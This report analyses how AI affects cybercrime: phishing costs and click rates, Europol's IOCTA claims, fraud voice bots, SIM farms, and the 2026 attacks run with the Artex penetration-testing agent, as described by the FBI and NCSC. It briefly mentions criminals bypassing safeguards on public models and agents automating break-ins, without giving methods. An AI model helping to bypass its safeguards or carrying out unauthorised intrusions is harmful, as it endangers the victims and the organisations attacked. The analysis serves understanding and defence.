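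Click rates differ so much between settings that no single figure describes AI phishing. Czybik and colleagues mention a test by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, especially in smaller companies. The university staff had received a warning and training material a week before their test, which probably lowered their click rate. But the university also let the emails past its spam filter.

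### What an AI phishing email costs

Cost is the stronger evidence for Europol's claim about scale. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per AI email, including the research on the target. Doing the same work by hand took them 34 minutes. Czybik and colleagues put their cost at three cents.

A cheaper email can be worth sending even if fewer people click on it. Heiding and colleagues price cheap labour at USD 5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, so seven minutes of writing costs about USD 0.64. At the click rates from the university test, a click costs around USD 2.64 when a person writes the emails and USD 0.30 when AI does. These figures leave out the cost of building the software.

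Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, and concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. Their expected revenue per email is:

revenue = m·p·q

Here p is the click rate, q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and m is the payment, which they set at USD 136. They had no reliable figure for q, so they used a marketing figure of 2.35%, the median rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. With these values, an AI email brings in about USD 1.72 and an expert's email USD 1.73. AI is more profitable only because they assume that an AI email takes one minute of a person's time and an expert's email takes 30.

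That assumption does not match the researchers' own experiment, which used one expert email for the whole group. Spread over 25 people, 30 minutes is 72 seconds each, which removes most of AI's advantage. The researchers reply, in effect and reasonably, that a single email would not suit a large and varied audience. AI's advantage should therefore be greatest for criminals with long lists of very different targets.

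The result also depends heavily on q. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the software costs about USD 16,120. With q at 2.35%, a criminal in a low-wage country has to target 10,213 people to recover that cost and match an ordinary wage. With q at 0.6%, the number rises to 54,123. They acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money, and that large profits may not last once people and companies adapt.

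### From clicks to profit

If every later step of a fraud worked as well as before, doubling the click rate would double revenue. Profit would rise even faster because some costs are fixed, as in the simple model earlier. But the later steps may work less well than before.

A phishing email has to get past spam filters before anyone can click on it. Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their control email until email programs accepted it, and they sent messages in batches of ten to avoid being blocked. AI can also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is far too few to show how it would handle a real inbox.

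The experiments also counted only how many people opened a link, not how many entered a password or lost money. Someone who trusts a well-written email may still notice a suspicious login page. A criminal who obtains a password often has to get past a second security check, and the bank may stop the payment. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university test, recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and limit the damage a stolen account can do.

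Fraudsters then have to move the money, often through money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts for a share. Suppose a gang has enough mules to empty ten accounts a week. If better emails bring it 20 stolen logins a week instead of ten, its income does not double until it recruits more mules, and each recruit costs money and might talk to the police. Confiscation is a weaker limit, since Europol estimates that authorities recover about 2% of criminal proceeds.

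If the extra clicks yield more logins than the gang can use, it can sell the rest through the trade that the IOCTA 2025 describes. It would earn less from selling them than from emptying the accounts itself, and if many gangs had logins to spare, the price of a stolen login would probably fall.

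## 2026: automated crime and the evidence for it

Europol titled the IOCTA 2026 *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime*, the first title in the series to mention AI. AI takes up less of the text than the title suggests. The four chapters open with 17 "key developments" in total, and only three mention AI, one each on fraud, ransomware and AI-made images of child abuse. The section on automation and AI is three paragraphs long.

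AI is much more prominent in the introduction. There Europol writes that as AI tools become more accessible, criminals can lower the entry barrier, scale up their operations and "increasingly commit crimes without direct involvement in the operations". Europol had been making the first two claims since 2023. The third is newer, and the SOCTA 2025 presented it only as a possibility.

### The velocity gap

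Europol says the "velocity gap" between criminals and police is widening, but it uses the term only in the introduction and doesn't measure the gap. The chapters give examples of criminals moving faster than police, but most don't involve AI. Police closed Archetyp, a drug market on the dark web, in June 2025. A new market called BlackOps opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Police also disrupted more than 100 servers belonging to the pro-Russian network NoName057(16) that July, but the network soon resumed its attacks.

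Fake websites are a good example of how AI could widen the gap. Europol says criminals exploit the time between registering a web address and the moment when police step in. A simple formula (again not Europol's) shows why that time matters:

profit = r·T − s

Here, r is what the site earns per hour, T is the number of hours before someone blocks it, and s is the cost of setting it up. If the site earns EUR 10 an hour and costs EUR 200 to set up, it has to stay online for 20 hours to break even. If AI cuts the setup cost to EUR 50, five hours are enough, so blocking the site after 12 hours no longer makes it unprofitable.

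Europol blames the delay on slow cross-border procedures and the lack of automated ways to report malicious addresses. Fixing these would shorten T whether or not criminals use AI.

### What criminals use AI for

According to Europol, fraudsters use generative AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, and to make business email compromise more realistic. They also use it to help write code and to produce conversation scripts for call-centre operators. A good script could let a fraud network hire people with less experience or weaker language skills, lowering the entry barrier for employees as well as organisers.

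Europol says fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to call large numbers of people and pass only promising victims to human operators. In the earlier model, a fraudster spends EUR 2 on each of 100 replies. If a bot first handles all 100 for EUR 0.10 each and passes 20 to the fraudster, the total cost of handling replies falls from EUR 200 to EUR 50, and the profit rises from EUR 100 to EUR 250.

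But only two of those 100 people were going to pay. If the bot wrongly rejects one of them, the fraudster loses EUR 500 in revenue and makes an overall loss of EUR 250. The main attraction of a bot is therefore probably that operators speak to 20 people instead of 100, which leaves them time for victims from a much larger campaign. Europol gives no case or figure showing how well the bots filter or how many fraud centres have them.

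Europol says that ransomware services increasingly offer affiliates AI functions, but it does not name a service or describe a function. It does describe an extortion service that the ransomware group DragonForce announced in August 2025. DragonForce analyses the stolen files and prepares call scripts and letters to pressure the victim. The fee can exceed 20% of the ransom, more than the ransomware group Qilin keeps for its entire service.

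An LLM could do much of this work, though Europol doesn't say whether DragonForce uses one. The fee may be high because affiliates still find the work difficult, or because DragonForce charges for results rather than effort. DragonForce would struggle to keep charging that much if affiliates could get the same material from an ordinary chatbot.

The only police case in the edition that clearly involves AI is the Danish abuse-image website, which was already in the SOCTA. Europol adds that the website's customers came from 29 countries.

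There is also little evidence on whether AI lowers the barriers to entry. In the fraud chapter, Europol says that crime-as-a-service and "technology advancements" continue to lower them, but it doesn't name AI. Public ransomware programmes let almost anyone sign up, and one, Phobos, needed minimal technical expertise. Forums remain a key entry point for aspiring cybercriminals because they offer tutorials, recruitment and vetting. A chatbot can replace the tutorials, but beginners still need other people for recruitment and vetting.

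### Whether criminals already use agentic AI

Europol's statements about agentic AI are hard to reconcile. In the fraud chapter, Europol writes that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime" and that its adoption "is set to" raise the threat from fraud to unprecedented levels. In the outlook, it writes that criminals "have already begun" using agentic systems that can conduct entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, but it cites no case or source for this.

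The two may be compatible. The fraud chapter covers only fraud, while the outlook covers all cybercrime. The outlook also describes what the systems can do, and a criminal might use one for only a single step. But a reader could easily conclude that fully automated crime was already happening in 2025. The chapter's introduction says it gives examples of what the future might look like, and *IOCTA 2026*, Riehle's (2026) summary for a legal digest, treats automated crime as a forecast.

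Europol is similarly unclear about which models criminals use. It calls the dark web "an important hub" for malicious LLMs, citing a November 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the fraud chapter, it says criminals frequently rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed, citing "industry intelligence". Both can be true, since malicious LLMs could have many sellers on the dark web but few buyers. Heavy use of public models would also fit the small market for malicious ones that researchers found in 2023.

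Europol calls the criminals' reliance on public models a vulnerability for them, presumably because the company that runs a model can see misuse and close the account. That protection is weaker for open models, which criminals can run on their own computers.

### A cost that AI does not remove

Europol identifies better telecommunications equipment, rather than AI, as the "primary operational evolution" in how fraudsters work. They use it to get round identity checks and make evidence harder to trace. Some now use devices that imitate a mobile phone mast, so nearby phones connect to them instead of the real network, while others rent SIM boxes.

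The Latvian SIM farm that police shut down in October 2025 shows how much physical work this involves. The phone numbers on its 40,000 cards were registered to people from more than 80 countries. Customers created 49 million accounts, more than 1,200 per card, so the group must have reused its numbers heavily or used many more cards than police counted. Most of the fraud involved phishing for access to email and bank accounts, but customers also used the service for extortion and migrant smuggling. Europol estimates the damage in the millions of euros.

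Europol says such farms underpin most online fraud, but does not explain how it knows this. To supply the farms, criminals travel to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk with little or no registration, then smuggle the cards to where the boxes are. AI cannot buy or smuggle the cards for them. An LLM can write a million messages for very little money, but the fraudster still needs phone numbers and accounts to send them from.

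AI might make SIM farms more valuable. If voice bots and chatbots let a fraud network hold more conversations, the network needs more phone numbers, and the owners of SIM farms can charge more. Police could then limit AI-assisted fraud by seizing equipment, and governments by restricting bulk sales of SIM cards. Europol says networks can rebuild their infrastructure indefinitely as long as such sales are possible.

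The physical equipment also limits how far offenders can distance themselves from the crime. A fraudster abroad can rent a SIM farm, but somebody has to buy the cards and look after the SIM boxes, and police can arrest that person.

### No estimate of AI's share

Europol does not estimate the share of cybercrime that involves AI, how much AI adds to criminal profits, or total fraud losses in the EU. Coverage of the edition sometimes adds numbers from other sources. *Europol Predicts Cybercrime ‘Velocity Gap’ Will Widen in 2026*, an article by the security company CybelAngel, sets a projection of global cybercrime costs that is not in Europol's text beside Europol's count of ransomware brands. The article also calls the brands "variants", as if they were 120 different programs.

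### AI agents in the attacks of autumn 2026

Much better evidence of automation appeared after Europol published the edition. It concerns break-ins to computer systems rather than fraud, and much of it involves Artex, an AI agent for penetration testing. In penetration testing, security specialists break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Artex's developer released it for free in summer 2026, and criminals soon used it on systems without the owners' permission. It can work with any LLM, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

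Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an alert about Artex that the FBI issued on 13 November. The FBI says attackers had used the tool since at least August to automate several stages of a break-in, from researching the target to stealing its data. In some attacks, they went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours. The FBI also says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

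This supports the claim about entry barriers more strongly than anything in Europol's edition, because it concerns a tool that attackers were using. The evidence would be stronger if the FBI had said how many of them were beginners.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and a typical attacker could already do everything the tools could. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

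Familiar attacks can still be profitable. Suppose a company has left an old password on the internet. A human attacker might never find it, because searching thousands of companies for such mistakes takes too long to be worthwhile. An AI agent can search cheaply, so small mistakes at unimportant companies become worth looking for. This would increase the number of victims even if attackers' technical skills did not improve.

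The NCSC had forecast something like this in May 2025, in more specific terms than Europol usually uses. It said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

The overall increase in cybercrime is less clear. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports could be true if some attackers switched to AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway.

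The agents are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of suspicious activity. That helps defenders, but it probably also means security agencies notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, uses stronger language, so the finding that AI adds no new capability may not hold for long.

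The EU's cybersecurity agency drew a similar conclusion about speed and scale, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

### How automated the attacks were

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to similar AI tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and says campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" in the title means "artificial intelligence". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order requires the FBI to use the term.

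People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The automation also ends when the attacker has the data. To make money, a criminal still has to sell the data or negotiate a ransom, and then launder the payment. The autumn attacks therefore show that agents can do most of the technical work of a break-in, but not that they run "entire criminal workflows", as Europol's outlook suggests they do.

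### Crime for profit and state espionage

Many of these attacks may not have been for money. Greig reports that both criminals and states use Artex, and the FBI's list of affected sectors includes defence and semiconductors, which interest spies at least as much as thieves. AI has not removed this difference in motive, and the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, even though it makes attackers faster and more efficient.

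The table shows what the FBI alert and press reports say about the motive in the main incidents.

| Target | What happened | Motive given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people | financial | Salina Post |
| Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems | none | Salina Post |
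| European Commission | attackers reportedly used Artex in a break-in in October | none | Martin |
| US public bodies and critical infrastructure | "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools | none | Skinner |

Only the South Korean attacks are clearly evidence about crime for profit, and the FBI does not say how much the attackers earned from them. It names no attackers in the December warning. Profit and state motives can also overlap, since states sometimes use criminals as proxies.

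### What the attacks mean for the service market

The autumn attacks suggest a different market from the one Europol warned about in 2023, when it expected criminals to sell chatbots without safeguards. Attackers could get Artex free. Its developer took it offline in October, but copies continued to circulate, and there is also a commercial version. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal did little to stop it spreading. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure how many criminals used Artex.

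The agent still needs a model to run on. The NCSC says attackers use cheap open models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. This reselling is a criminal service that exists because of AI, but the product is an ordinary model. Most of the working malicious LLMs that researchers tested in 2023 were also ordinary models.

Initial access brokers could lose from this change. If beginners can break into companies within hours, more access will be for sale and its price should fall. Ransomware affiliates might also stop buying access and use an agent to find it instead. But brokers can use the same agents to break into more companies, and the most capable brokers may earn more even at lower prices.
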